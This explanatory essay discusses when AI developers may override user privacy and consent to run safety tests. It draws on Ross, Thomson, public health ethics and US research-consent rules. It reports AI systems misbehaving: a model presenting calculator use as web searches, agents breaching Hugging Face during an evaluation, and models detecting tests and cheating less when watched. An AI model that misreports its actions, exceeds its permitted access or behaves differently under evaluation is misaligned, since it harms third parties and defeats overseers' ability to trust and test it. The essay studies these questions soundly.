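# Overriding user privacy and other norms in AI safety testing: when it is justified and who should decide

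## What norms can a safety test break, and why break them?

Before a company releases a new AI model, it has to find out how the model behaves. It can write test prompts itself, or it can take recent conversations between people and the previous model, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model answer instead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does both. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the second method, called Deployment Simulation. Invented prompts don't intrude on anyone's privacy. With real conversations, the company can predict more reliably how the new model will behave after release, but the people who wrote them wanted help with a contract or a sick child and did not offer their conversations for testing.

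A safety test, or safety evaluation, checks whether an AI system behaves harmfully or whether people could use it to cause harm. Developers make these tests more realistic by using real conversations, live products and the open internet, all of which involve people to whom they have obligations. To override a norm is to act against it while it still applies because, rightly or wrongly, another reason is judged more important. Tests on real conversations do not always override a norm. For example, OpenAI says it replayed only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to improve its models with their data, and someone who knowingly gave that permission has much less reason to complain than someone who refused it.

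### Testing, monitoring, safeguards and product experiments

Arguments about "safety" and user data tend to run together four activities that do quite different things to the user.

| Activity | What the developer is after | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Whether the model behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm | Nothing directly, if the test runs on copies; the user's words may serve as test material |
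| Misuse monitoring | Whether a particular user is breaking the rules | A warning, a suspension or a report to the authorities may follow |
| Safeguard that changes outputs | Preventing harm during the conversation itself | The user gets a refusal, an altered answer or an answer from another model |
| Product experiment | Which version people like, use or pay for | Different users get different versions |

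"Monitoring" can mean observing how a model behaves or checking whether customers misuse it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses the word in the first sense when it lists monitoring during training and internal use among the ways to measure alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

One set of conversations can serve several of these purposes at once. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI "judges" to read past ChatGPT conversations, pick out those in which the user's mood got worse, and check whether the model had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, the model was at fault because it had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and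 the user lost data. In another, a user wanted a polished message asking someone close to them for a gift card, which is a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan notes that OpenAI would treat any use of the text to mislead someone as human misuse, which may lead to action against the account. A third user had grown tired of the assistant ending eight replies in a row with the same offer.

The search for model faults also turned up a product complaint and a possible lead against a customer. The users' settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, but agreeing to that doesn't obviously mean agreeing to a search that could lead to them losing their accounts.

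### The norms and the people they protect

Privacy protects a person's control over who learns what about them, and confidentiality binds anyone who receives information in trust. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that people ask chatbots about medical worries, describe arguments with a spouse when seeking relationship advice, and upload documents containing financial information. An engineer who reads about one of those arguments while checking a test result learns about both the user and the spouse, who may never have used the chatbot.

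The norm of consent protects a user's choice about how her data is used, even when none of it leaks. Suppose she turns off the setting that lets a company use her conversations to improve its models, and the company puts them in a test set anyway. The company has wronged her even if software removes every name and no person reads the conversations.

Honesty about the product protects people from false beliefs about what they are getting. If a subscriber selects a named model and the company, without telling her, sends her questions to an experimental version to test it, she may rely on answers she would otherwise have checked.

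Breaking a promise raises a further problem, because people make plans that depend on it. A law firm might choose a provider that promises not to store prompts, then give its own clients assurances based on that promise. If the provider later starts keeping prompts to look for abuse, the firm unknowingly breaks its word to its clients. A retention rule at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made this a practical question.

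The safety and property of outsiders is the only item on the list that doesn't concern customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the summer of 2026. The agents were working on a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. No privacy setting or contract with users could have authorised the breach, because Hugging Face had agreed to neither.

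### Why invented prompts fall short

Developers can write test prompts only for failures they can imagine, and some failures are too odd to anticipate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, had a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI says that an automated review of replayed conversations would have found this habit before release, though it made that claim in hindsight. The spreadsheet macro is a more ordinary case, in which the request was ambiguous and the damage became visible only because the user came back to complain.

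A developer can get some of the realism of customer use from its own employees. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Staff were using the model on a limited scale and under monitoring. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what staff had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This supports the case for testing under realistic conditions.

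Testers need large samples to find rare failures. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of messages, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly drawn messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95% chance requires roughly 3/*p* messages. OpenAI reports that, in its experiments so far, its replay method is limited to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare requires about 600,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

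Even a million prompts generated by another model would reflect that model's tendencies, so the number of failures they produced would be a poor measure of how often the public will encounter them. Real conversations solve this problem, but the rarer the failure, the more people's conversations the test needs. They are not the right tool for the rarest and gravest failures. OpenAI itself says that adversarial tests, in which experts try to provoke the worst behaviour, remain necessary for those. Preventing catastrophe is therefore a weak reason to replay ordinary chats.

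### Evaluation awareness

The remaining reason, much more pressing since 2025, is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, which can change how it behaves. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*, but not the tendency to think about tests unprompted and act on the thought. They assembled 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models which were which. Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families scored highest in its family.

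Those figures probably overstate how often models notice tests on their own, since the researchers asked them outright. The real conversations also came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Counting only unprompted remarks understates recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Such remarks were already frequent in 2025. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. There is some evidence that models also recognise tests silently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six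 models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each.

The trend extends beyond one company or country. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

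The evidence is less settled on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), an experiment on bias in models' answers, found that adding a line announcing a test of the model's behaviour made models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a similar line to a task that tempts models to cheat. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task.

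In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a test and in comparable real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The obvious fear is the reverse, that models behave well in tests and worse outside.

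The results depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models that they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. This may partly reconcile the studies, because the other two experiments used lines that described the test as one *of behaviour*, which already hints at its purpose. However, the test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models from one company are a small sample.

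A model that knows it is being tested can look better or worse than it really is, so developers cannot correct for the effect by simply lowering its scores. The only remedy is a test that does not look like one, which developers can build from real conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional test material. The traditional examples OpenAI names are coding benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from comparing programming tasks with ordinary chat.

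Using real conversations does not fully prevent models from suspecting a test. The models in the Codex study wrote that they were under evaluation in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that models can recognize a replayed conversation when the simulated tools return inconsistent answers, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The search for realism therefore has no clear end, and it pushes developers from old conversations towards live tools and systems.

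### De-identification and retention

Developers who use real conversations usually offer some protection in return, by removing identifying details or by limiting how long they keep the data.

De-identified data is data from which someone has removed names, account numbers and similar identifiers. In a table of customers, this means deleting columns, but free text is harder because software has to find the identifying details within sentences. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say that OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before it used the conversations, and that they published only aggregate results. But a message can reveal who wrote it without containing a name. If the writer says she is the only vet on the island and her husband has just lost the election for mayor, every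 neighbour would know who she is. "De-identified" is therefore a weaker term than "anonymous", which implies that nobody can reasonably trace the data back to a person.

Removing names takes little away from a safety test, because the test depends on the situation rather than on who was involved. Misuse monitoring needs identities, because a developer that wants to suspend an account has to know whose it is. A company that says it must keep identities "for safety" is usually talking about monitoring rather than testing.

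A retention rule sets what data the developer keeps after the system has answered, for how long and for what purpose. Under zero data retention (ZDR), which some providers offer to eligible business customers, the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them, so testers cannot replay them later. Permission to keep data does not automatically include permission to use it for testing. For example, a company may be allowed to hold a conversation for thirty days to detect abuse, but not to test a new model on it. Deleting the conversation can also leave a copy behind if someone has added it to a test set that is kept longer. Any data a company keeps can be stolen or demanded by a court.

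### "Safety" as a licence

Neither protection limits what the developer does with the data in the meantime, and the developer can justify many uses as "safety" because almost any fact about how people use a product has some bearing on whether it might harm them. Sheahan's analysis found that GPT-5 struck users as less colloquial than the older GPT-4o, and it counted tiresome follow-up questions as a borderline breach of the Model Spec. It is reasonable for a company to want to know these things, but they are also market research. A developer that can predict its next model's faults releases with more confidence and gives customers fewer reasons to leave, so it gains commercially from work that it describes, often accurately, as safety work.

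In a lawsuit reported by ITPro, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation concerns incidents of lost control more than the use of conversations. A profit motive does not make a safety test a pretext. Drug companies gain from trials that show their products to be safe, and patients still need those trials. The user who lost the spreadsheet rows is better off if OpenAI finds and fixes the fault, whatever else OpenAI gains. But calling something a safety test should not be enough to justify it, because the same conversations could be used to study either dangerous behaviour or customer loyalty.

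Outsiders have difficulty judging a developer's motives. In a companion post on public chat data, OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot access real conversations because they are private. The most informative evidence therefore often stays with the company, which has an interest in the result. OpenAI has since agreed to let four independent organisations work inside its laboratories, with access to training and evaluation data where their work requires it. If that data includes users' conversations, checking the developer's motives this way also exposes those conversations to more people.

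## What must be shown before a norm may be overridden?

Calling a plan a safety test does not show that a developer may break a norm to carry it out. Philosophers have asked more generally when someone may break a promise, or take another person's property, for the sake of something more important. Much later work builds on the answer Ross gave in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he opposed two simpler theories. Immanuel Kant had held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, have no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so a promise matters only because of the consequences of keeping it.

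Ross thought that neither Kant's theory nor Moore's fits what people believe when they reflect. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and passes a serious accident on the way. Kant's theory requires him to keep walking. Moore's requires him to stop because that would do more good, but Ross thought the man would not decide by adding up the good on each side. He would recognize a duty to his friend and a duty to the injured, and judge that the injured have the stronger claim.

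Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning duties that a person would have to carry out if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. He admitted that the Latin misleadingly suggests a first impression that may turn out to be mistaken. The duty to the friend is real, and it still counts against breaking the appointment even when the accident matters more. Ross's list includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming anyone. Promises include implicit ones, which people make when they deliberately lead others to rely on them. A company that offers a setting to stop it using people's conversations for its models has made at least an implicit promise not to use them when someone chooses that setting.

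Some of these duties normally weigh more than the duty to do good in general. Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. He thought almost nobody would consider the one extra unit a reason to break the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that he believed only a substantial gain could justify breaking it. If he was right, a developer that promised not to use certain data cannot justify using it merely by showing that its test would be slightly better.

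### Infringing a right and violating it

Judith Jarvis Thomson worked out a similar idea for rights. In the main example of *Some Ruminations on Rights* (Thomson 1977), a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach belongs to a man who is out of town and keeps it in a locked box on his back porch. Thomson thinks the rescuers may break the box open. They infringe the owner's rights by doing this without his consent, but they do not violate those rights, because she defines a violation as a wrongful infringement.

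Thomson argues that the rescuers infringed the owner's right to the drug. They will have to offer him some or all of the cost of the box and the drug, and it is hard to see why they would owe him anything if he had no right. She therefore rejects the claim that he never had a right to keep the drug from a dying child. A privacy policy with an exception for every conceivable use resembles that claim, because it promises users so little that the company can say it never broke a promise.

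In a second version, the rescuers reach the owner by telephone and he refuses. Thomson thinks that whether they may go ahead then depends on how much the box and the drug matter to him. If they matter little, his refusal is indecent and the rescuers may go ahead. If he values them immensely, and for no disreputable reason, she thinks the rescuers must hold back, though she has considerable sympathy with people who disagree. She contrasts snapping somebody's toothpick with burning the last photograph of his dead mother. On her view, a right becomes harder to override as its holder cares more about what it protects.

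A user who has turned off the data setting has refused to let the developer use her data, but the developer usually can't tell how much she minds. The same setting covers a request for a pasta recipe, which she may hardly mind sharing, and a question about an abortion, which she may mind sharing a great deal.

### The five conditions

In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) turned this way of thinking into five conditions that officials must satisfy before overriding norms of liberty, privacy or justice to protect a population's health. They reject any fixed ranking, such as always putting health before privacy or liberty before health, and doubt that anyone could write a formula for all such conflicts.

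Effectiveness means that the infringement will probably protect public health. For example, when doctors could do little for mothers with HIV or their babies, some people called for compulsory testing of pregnant women. Childress and colleagues judge that those proposals failed all five conditions. After researchers established that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission from mother to child, the argument shifted towards some kind of screening, and people then disputed whether it should be compulsory. Similarly, a safety test protects nobody if the developer will release the model unchanged whatever the test finds.

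Proportionality means that the probable benefits outweigh the norms that the policy infringes, together with any other bad effects it has.

To satisfy necessity, officials must look for a less troubling way to reach the goal. If payments would persuade people with tuberculosis to finish their treatment, and all else is equal, officials should pay them rather than lock them up. Those who favour detention carry the burden of proof and need a good-faith belief, backed by reasons, that nothing milder will work, though in many cases they need not try milder measures first. Some of the ten authors thought "necessity" too strong a word, but they agreed on its purpose, which is to make officials show more than that a policy works and does more good than harm.

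Least infringement limits how far the chosen policy may go. Officials who must breach confidentiality should disclose only the kind and amount of information that the goal requires, and only to the people who need it.

Public justification means officials explain the infringement to the people it affects whenever possible, and give reasons those people could in principle accept. Philosophers often call this a publicity condition. Childress and colleagues allow officials to withhold some information for a time in rare cases, such as when the data are unreliable or when news of a cluster of suicides might cause more. They also want officials to consult the people affected while the policy is still a draft.

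Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement are logically equivalent, because a policy is not necessary if a less infringing one could achieve the same goal. They point out that a high enough tax on sugary drinks amounts to a ban, so the two conditions cannot be separated by saying that necessity concerns the kind of measure and least infringement its degree.

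They observe, more usefully, that the necessity test compares only measures that work equally well. If the more intrusive measure also works better, the test does not determine which to choose. They add that officials may do more good by combining several measures than by using only the least intrusive one. The same is true of developers, who usually combine invented prompts with real conversations and have to justify using the real ones by what they add.

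### Two related lists

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had already set limits on this kind of weighing in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook. *Challenging Operations*, an ethical framework for humanitarian aid workers, summarises the six conditions in the textbook's 2009 edition. Courts use a third list, the proportionality test, when a government restricts a basic right. The test developed in German public law, and European-level courts and courts in Canada and many other countries now apply versions of it.

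| Question | Childress and colleagues | Beauchamp and Childress | Proportionality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal good enough? | Taken for granted, since the goal is public health | Good reasons to prefer the overriding norm | Legitimate aim |
| Will it work? | Effectiveness | Realistic prospect of success | Suitability |
| Is there a better way? | Necessity | No morally preferable alternative | Necessity |
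| Could it intrude less? | Least infringement | Lowest level of infringement, with bad effects kept to a minimum | Part of necessity |
| Is it worth the cost? | Proportionality | Part of the good reasons | Balance in the narrow sense |
| Is it fair and open? | Public justification | Impartial treatment of everyone affected | No separate stage |

Childress and colleagues use "proportionality" for one condition, while lawyers use it for the whole test. Under both approaches, a policy can work, do more good than harm, and still be impermissible. The legal test's suitability stage is easy to pass because a measure usually needs only to contribute something to its aim, whereas Childress and colleagues require that it will probably succeed. When a fundamental liberty is at stake, American courts apply a stricter version called strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling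 interest and use the least restrictive means.

Public health officials can leave out the requirement of a legitimate aim more easily than any other, because a health department exists to protect health. AI developers can leave it out least easily, because they also have commercial aims. A developer should therefore name its aim before counting any benefits, and then count only benefits that serve that aim. The courts' list, in turn, has no separate stage at which the government must explain itself to the people affected. Governments explain themselves in court and in parliament, but a company that tests in private may never have to explain itself to anyone.

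Data protection law has a related balancing exercise, the legitimate-interests test, with its own rules.

### Contextual integrity

Anyone using these three lists must already know what the norm is. With personal information this is often difficult, since people share the same fact freely in one place and guard it in another. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, built her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on this observation. Its fullest statement is in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes a flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it moves, such as in confidence or for payment. Each social setting has its own norms for these. A doctor respects the norms of medicine when he tells a specialist about his patient's miscarriage, but breaks them if he tells her employer, even if the employer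 never repeats it.

A flow of information that departs from settled norms is presumed to be a breach, but Nissenbaum allows a defence. Its defender has to compare the new flow with the old one, first by how each affects people's interests and values such as fairness and freedom, and then by how well each serves the purposes of the setting. For example, a hospital can appeal to medicine's purpose of healing the sick if it lets researchers search its records to identify a drug that causes strokes, but not if it sells the records to advertisers, even if it spends the money on a good cause.

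Chatbots make the purpose harder to identify, because people use the same chatbot for matters they would otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. The purpose therefore has to be judged from the conversation rather than the product. When a mother asks about her child's fever, she wants advice that will not hurt him. A developer can appeal to that purpose if it replays her question to check whether the next model gives dangerous advice, but not if it replays the question to find the most engaging closing line. Her purpose gives the developer a reason for the test, but it does not cancel her refusal if she has turned off the setting that permits such use.

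A critic could object that chatbots are too new to have settled norms, and that the companies are creating the norms themselves. If privacy depended only on what people expect, a company could make any practice acceptable by continuing it until nobody was surprised. Nissenbaum's appeal to purposes partly protects against this, because a practice can become familiar without serving the setting's purpose any better.

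### An invented test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model gives dangerous answers about medicines. In one week, users who have turned off the data setting held 200,000 conversations about medicines with the current model. The developer still has them because it keeps all conversations for thirty days to detect abuse, and it proposes to replay them on the next model. The replay will produce 100 dangerous answers. Software will flag 1,000 answers for pharmacists to read, including 90 of the dangerous ones. These come from twelve distinct faults, such as mistaking a weekly dose for a daily one. If the model were released with the twelve faults, they would injure 40 people a month.

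The plan is effective if the engineers can correct the faults and the company will hold back the model until they have done so. It also looks proportionate. Pharmacists who owe a duty of confidentiality will read 1,000 people's conversations, and the company will break its promise to everyone else in the set as well. Both count against the plan, but preventing 40 injuries a month does far more good than Ross's one extra unit.

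The plan can still fail on necessity, because the company also has plenty of conversations from users who allow it to test with them. Dangerous answers are slightly rarer in these conversations, one in 2,500 instead of one in 2,000, because people with complicated prescriptions are more likely to turn off the setting that allows testing. A set of 250,000 permitted conversations still produces 100 dangerous answers. The software again catches 90 of them, and the pharmacists have about 1,230 conversations to read. If these expose the same twelve faults, the company may not use the refused conversations, because it would be breaking its word only to save some computing time and have the pharmacists read 230 fewer conversations.

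Thomson gives an imagined opponent a parallel argument. In this argument, someone with ample supplies of a drug may not take Smith's small supply to save Jones, because Jones's need overrides Smith's right only if nobody can provide the drug in any other way.

The case changes if the permitted conversations expose only nine of the twelve faults, because the other three concern HIV drugs and psychiatric medicines, which people prefer to discuss with the setting off. The two methods no longer work equally well, so, as Allen and Selgelid observe, the company can't use necessity to choose between them. It has to weigh benefits against harms again. The nine faults account for 34 of the 40 injuries, and the company can prevent those with permitted data, so the benefit of breaking its word shrinks to preventing the other six. If the company still cites all 40 to defend the plan, it is counting injuries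 that it could prevent without breaking its word.

Least infringement also reduces the intrusion on privacy. Only 8,000 of the refused conversations mention the drugs in question, and about 40 of those would reach a pharmacist. If each of the three faults appears once in 1,600 such conversations and the software catches 90% of cases, the test has about a 1% chance of missing any given fault. With 4,000 conversations that chance would rise to about 10%, so the company cannot use many fewer than 8,000. It can also show the pharmacists only the passage about the medicine and delete the copies afterwards.

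The company could also ask users for consent, which researchers have found ways to do even for quite intrusive studies. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes a browser plugin, with its own informed-consent process, that the team built to study what personalised services show people. If 5% of the users concerned agreed, the developer would gain 400 relevant conversations a week and need twenty weeks to collect 8,000. Those who agreed might also differ from those who did not. Meanwhile, the model could refer anyone who asks about these drugs to a pharmacist. That would prevent the six injuries a month without any replay, though some people would lose a useful answer.

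Whether the referral counts as an alternative depends on how the company describes its goal. If the goal is to find the three faults, the company needs the refused conversations, but if it is to prevent injuries, the referral works at least as well. A developer can make almost any method look necessary by describing its goal narrowly enough, so it should describe the goal as preventing a particular harm. Given these numbers, the company should restrict the answers and ask for volunteers, because it would bear most of the remaining burden of delay. The case for an override would be stronger if the people sent away from the chatbot had no pharmacist to consult.

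The company could easily justify its decision publicly, since the conversations are over and an announcement cannot distort the results. It might fear that users would leave if they knew, but their anger would be evidence that the broken promise matters to them, and the company should have counted that as a harm.

### Objections

Many critics doubt that anyone can weigh harms as different as a stranger seeing someone's HIV status and another person being poisoned, since the two have no common unit. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) contains a version of this objection, which is that one cannot set the weight of conflicting principles without a theory of what is good and bad for human beings, and that Beauchamp and Childress's framework lacks one. Ross replied to critics who prefer to maximise the good that they too have to compare unlike goods, such as knowledge and pleasure, and end up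 relying on an opinion.

That reply shows only that the other side has the same problem. A better reply is that most of the comparisons in the invented test needed no common unit. It took no theory of the good to see that 8,000 conversations are fewer than 200,000, or that permitted data would be enough, while using refused data would break a promise. Beauchamp and Childress's own example of balancing, which *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, is similar. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her. She considers whether another doctor could take the case and whether the library could wait. Either might remove the conflict before she has to weigh anything. The objection still applies to the comparisons that remain, such as six injuries against 8,000 broken promises. Reasonable people will disagree about that, and Ross himself thought such a judgement is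 never more than a considered opinion.

Others object that rights exist to stop this kind of calculation. The philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. Jürgen Habermas complained that courts which balance rights against public policies reduce rights to one value among many. Thomson accepts part of this objection. Like Nozick, she thinks that doing more good overall does not by itself justify an act, even when the total counts infringements of rights. If a villain threatens to kill five people unless you kill one, you may not kill the one. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot justify reading private conversations merely by claiming that the test will prevent more privacy breaches by thieves.

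But Thomson uses the locked box to argue that not all rights are absolute, and even Nozick left open whether preventing a moral catastrophe could justify overriding them. European human rights law allows the right to privacy to be balanced against other interests, but not the right to be free from torture. If a data setting were absolute, a company would be forbidden to open one conversation even to find a kidnapped child, and hardly anyone would accept that. The objection does explain why necessity matters so much, because a right that gave way to every net benefit would protect very little.

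A more practical objection is that the developer weighs the case and also profits from the result. Childress and colleagues wrote mainly about public officials, who answer to voters, at least in theory. Discussing policies with mixed motives, they suggest that consistency across many cases can guard against rationalisation and bad faith. A developer could check its consistency by imagining that a rival wanted to use the developer's confidential staff messages to test a model, for the same expected benefit. If it would reject the rival's argument, it should distrust its own. Beauchamp and Childress's demand for impartiality supports the same check. However, the developer should not decide alone, because an interested party can apply all of these checks and still find in its own favour, and better conditions will not prevent that.

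The last objection concerns disasters that nobody can rule out. If a test has a one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people, its expected benefit is eight lives, which would outweigh the privacy of a great many conversations. But anyone can claim a one in a billion chance without evidence. Childress and colleagues' requirement that an infringement *probably* protect people would exclude such arguments, but read strictly it would also exclude sensible precautions against rare accidents.

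The German legal theorist Robert Alexy offers a middle way. He grades the importance of each side as 1, 2 or 4 and multiplies it by the reliability of the evidence, graded as 1, ½ or ¼. If the two principles have equal abstract weight, a benefit of the highest importance that rests on barely tenable evidence scores 4 × ¼ = 1, while a moderate but certain intrusion scores 2 × 1 = 2, so the intrusion is not justified. The grades are crude, and because they stop at 4, the end of the world scores much the same as any other grave harm. Still, the formula rests on the sound principle that more serious intrusions should require better evidence.

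A developer who cites a catastrophe to justify a test should also count only the amount by which the test would reduce the risk. If the test would remove a hundredth of that one-in-a-billion risk, the expected benefit falls from eight lives to 0.08. The developer should be able to describe how the disaster would come about and which test result would lead it to withhold or change the model. If no result would lead it to do either, the size of the disaster is irrelevant to whether the test is justified.

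### What the developer owes afterwards

A developer that meets every condition still has obligations to the people whose norm it broke. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and recognises a duty to make it up somehow to the other person. Thomson argues that saving the child is everyone's burden, so the owner of the drug should bear the same share of the cost as each rescuer. If four rescuers do 100 dollars' worth of damage, they and the owner should each bear 20 dollars, so the rescuers owe the owner 80.

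Thomson's sums do not transfer neatly to AI companies. The rescuers gained nothing from the child's recovery, but a developer gets a product to sell, so it has less justification for leaving users to bear part of the loss. Some harms also cannot be compensated. A pharmacist cannot forget what she has read, and if a leak exposes a user's diagnosis, money may not restore his job or marriage. Thomson considers the idea that people have a separate and stronger right not to lose something without compensation. If they do, a developer that could never compensate users for the likely harm has a reason not to begin the test.

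People can't claim anything until they know about the override. In the invented test, the company could send a notice to every user who had turned off the setting, saying that it had replayed conversations about certain medicines and explaining why. A general notice with a way to enquire may be better than personal letters to the 40 people whose words reached a pharmacist. Letters might seem more respectful, but to send them the company would have to keep names attached to the most sensitive records in the test. How long a developer may delay the notice is a harder question when secrecy is part of the test.

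An apology usually admits a wrong, and here the company did nothing wrong. It can still acknowledge the promise and say it regrets breaking it. If it says it acted "in line with our policies", it denies that there was anything to regret.

Repair includes deleting the copies, reversing any penalty a user received because of the test, and paying for losses. The company should also make the next override less likely, for instance by recruiting volunteers who take these medicines, since it can no longer claim that the need was unexpected.

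If the override was unjustified, Ross's duty of reparation applies, because that duty arises from a previous wrongful act. A company owes its users a full apology and full compensation if it replayed conversations they had refused to let it use, when the conversations it had permission to use would have exposed the same faults.

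## When may people be tested without their consent?

Medical and social researchers have studied people without their consent for much longer than AI developers have, and the United States has written rules for when they may do so. Their five criteria overlap with the conditions in the previous section, although the rules grew out of a code that required consent without exception.

### From Nuremberg to Belmont

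In December 1946, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began trying 23 German physicians and administrators. Prosecutors presented evidence of experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Several of the doctors argued that their experiments differed little from pre-war German and American ones, and that no international law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. This argument worried two American doctors working with the prosecution, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*. One of them, Leo Alexander, wrote a memorandum with six conditions for legitimate research. The judges revised these into the ten conditions of the Nuremberg Code, which they included in their verdict of August 1947.

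The Nuremberg Code begins by calling the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be free from force and deceit, must know the purpose and hazards of the experiment, and must be able to stop it if they cannot go on. Even with consent, the experiment must promise results for the good of society that no other method could produce. These requirements suit experiments that can injure or kill, but they are less suited to research on old hospital records, because many of the patients may have died or moved away.

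The Nuremberg Code's legal force was never well established, and American researchers went on abusing people after the war. In the Tuskegee study, they observed untreated syphilis in poor black men in the rural South and kept effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress created a national commission on research ethics, which published its principles in 1979 as *The Belmont Report*. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still uses these principles.

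The commission based the requirement for consent on the principle of respect for persons, which requires researchers to let people make their own choices and to protect those who are less able to choose, such as young children. A second principle, beneficence, requires researchers to avoid harm, maximize likely benefits and minimize likely harms. The third, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research. The commission warned researchers against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. This warning also applies to a company that can always reach its users.

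### The criteria for a waiver

The US regulations that put these principles into practice are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), researchers must normally get informed consent before involving anyone in a study. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research at a university or hospital, may waive this requirement if it finds and documents that the study meets five criteria.

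The study must pose no more than minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Because daily life is more dangerous for a soldier than for a librarian, an advisory committee to HHS recommended in 2008 that review boards use the daily life of an average person as the fixed threshold. The board must still estimate the risk for the people who will actually take part. A sad film might be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone who has recently attempted suicide.

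**Practicability.** The research must be impracticable without the waiver. The committee stressed that it is not enough for consent to be difficult to collect, and that cost, speed and convenience should not decide the matter alone. It accepted other reasons, such as that the people who agree may differ enough from the rest to distort the results, that explaining the purpose may change how subjects behave, or that asking can intrude on privacy if researchers would have to attach names to anonymous records to find people. The committee also suggested asking whether there is a good scientific and ethical reason not to use people who can consent. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) applies the committee's advice to the current rule.

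The committee judges whether getting consent is practicable for the research as the researcher has defined it, so a narrow enough aim can make consent look impossible. The necessity requirement has the same problem.

If the study uses private information that identifies people, the board must find that researchers could not practicably do the study without identifying information. Federal agencies added this criterion when they revised the rule.

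The waiver may not adversely affect the rights or welfare of the people concerned. The committee suggested that boards ask whether they would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose, and whether another law gives them a right to be asked. It gave the example of research on placentas, which have a special meaning in some cultures. Using one without the mother's permission could wrong her even though it poses no risk to her health.

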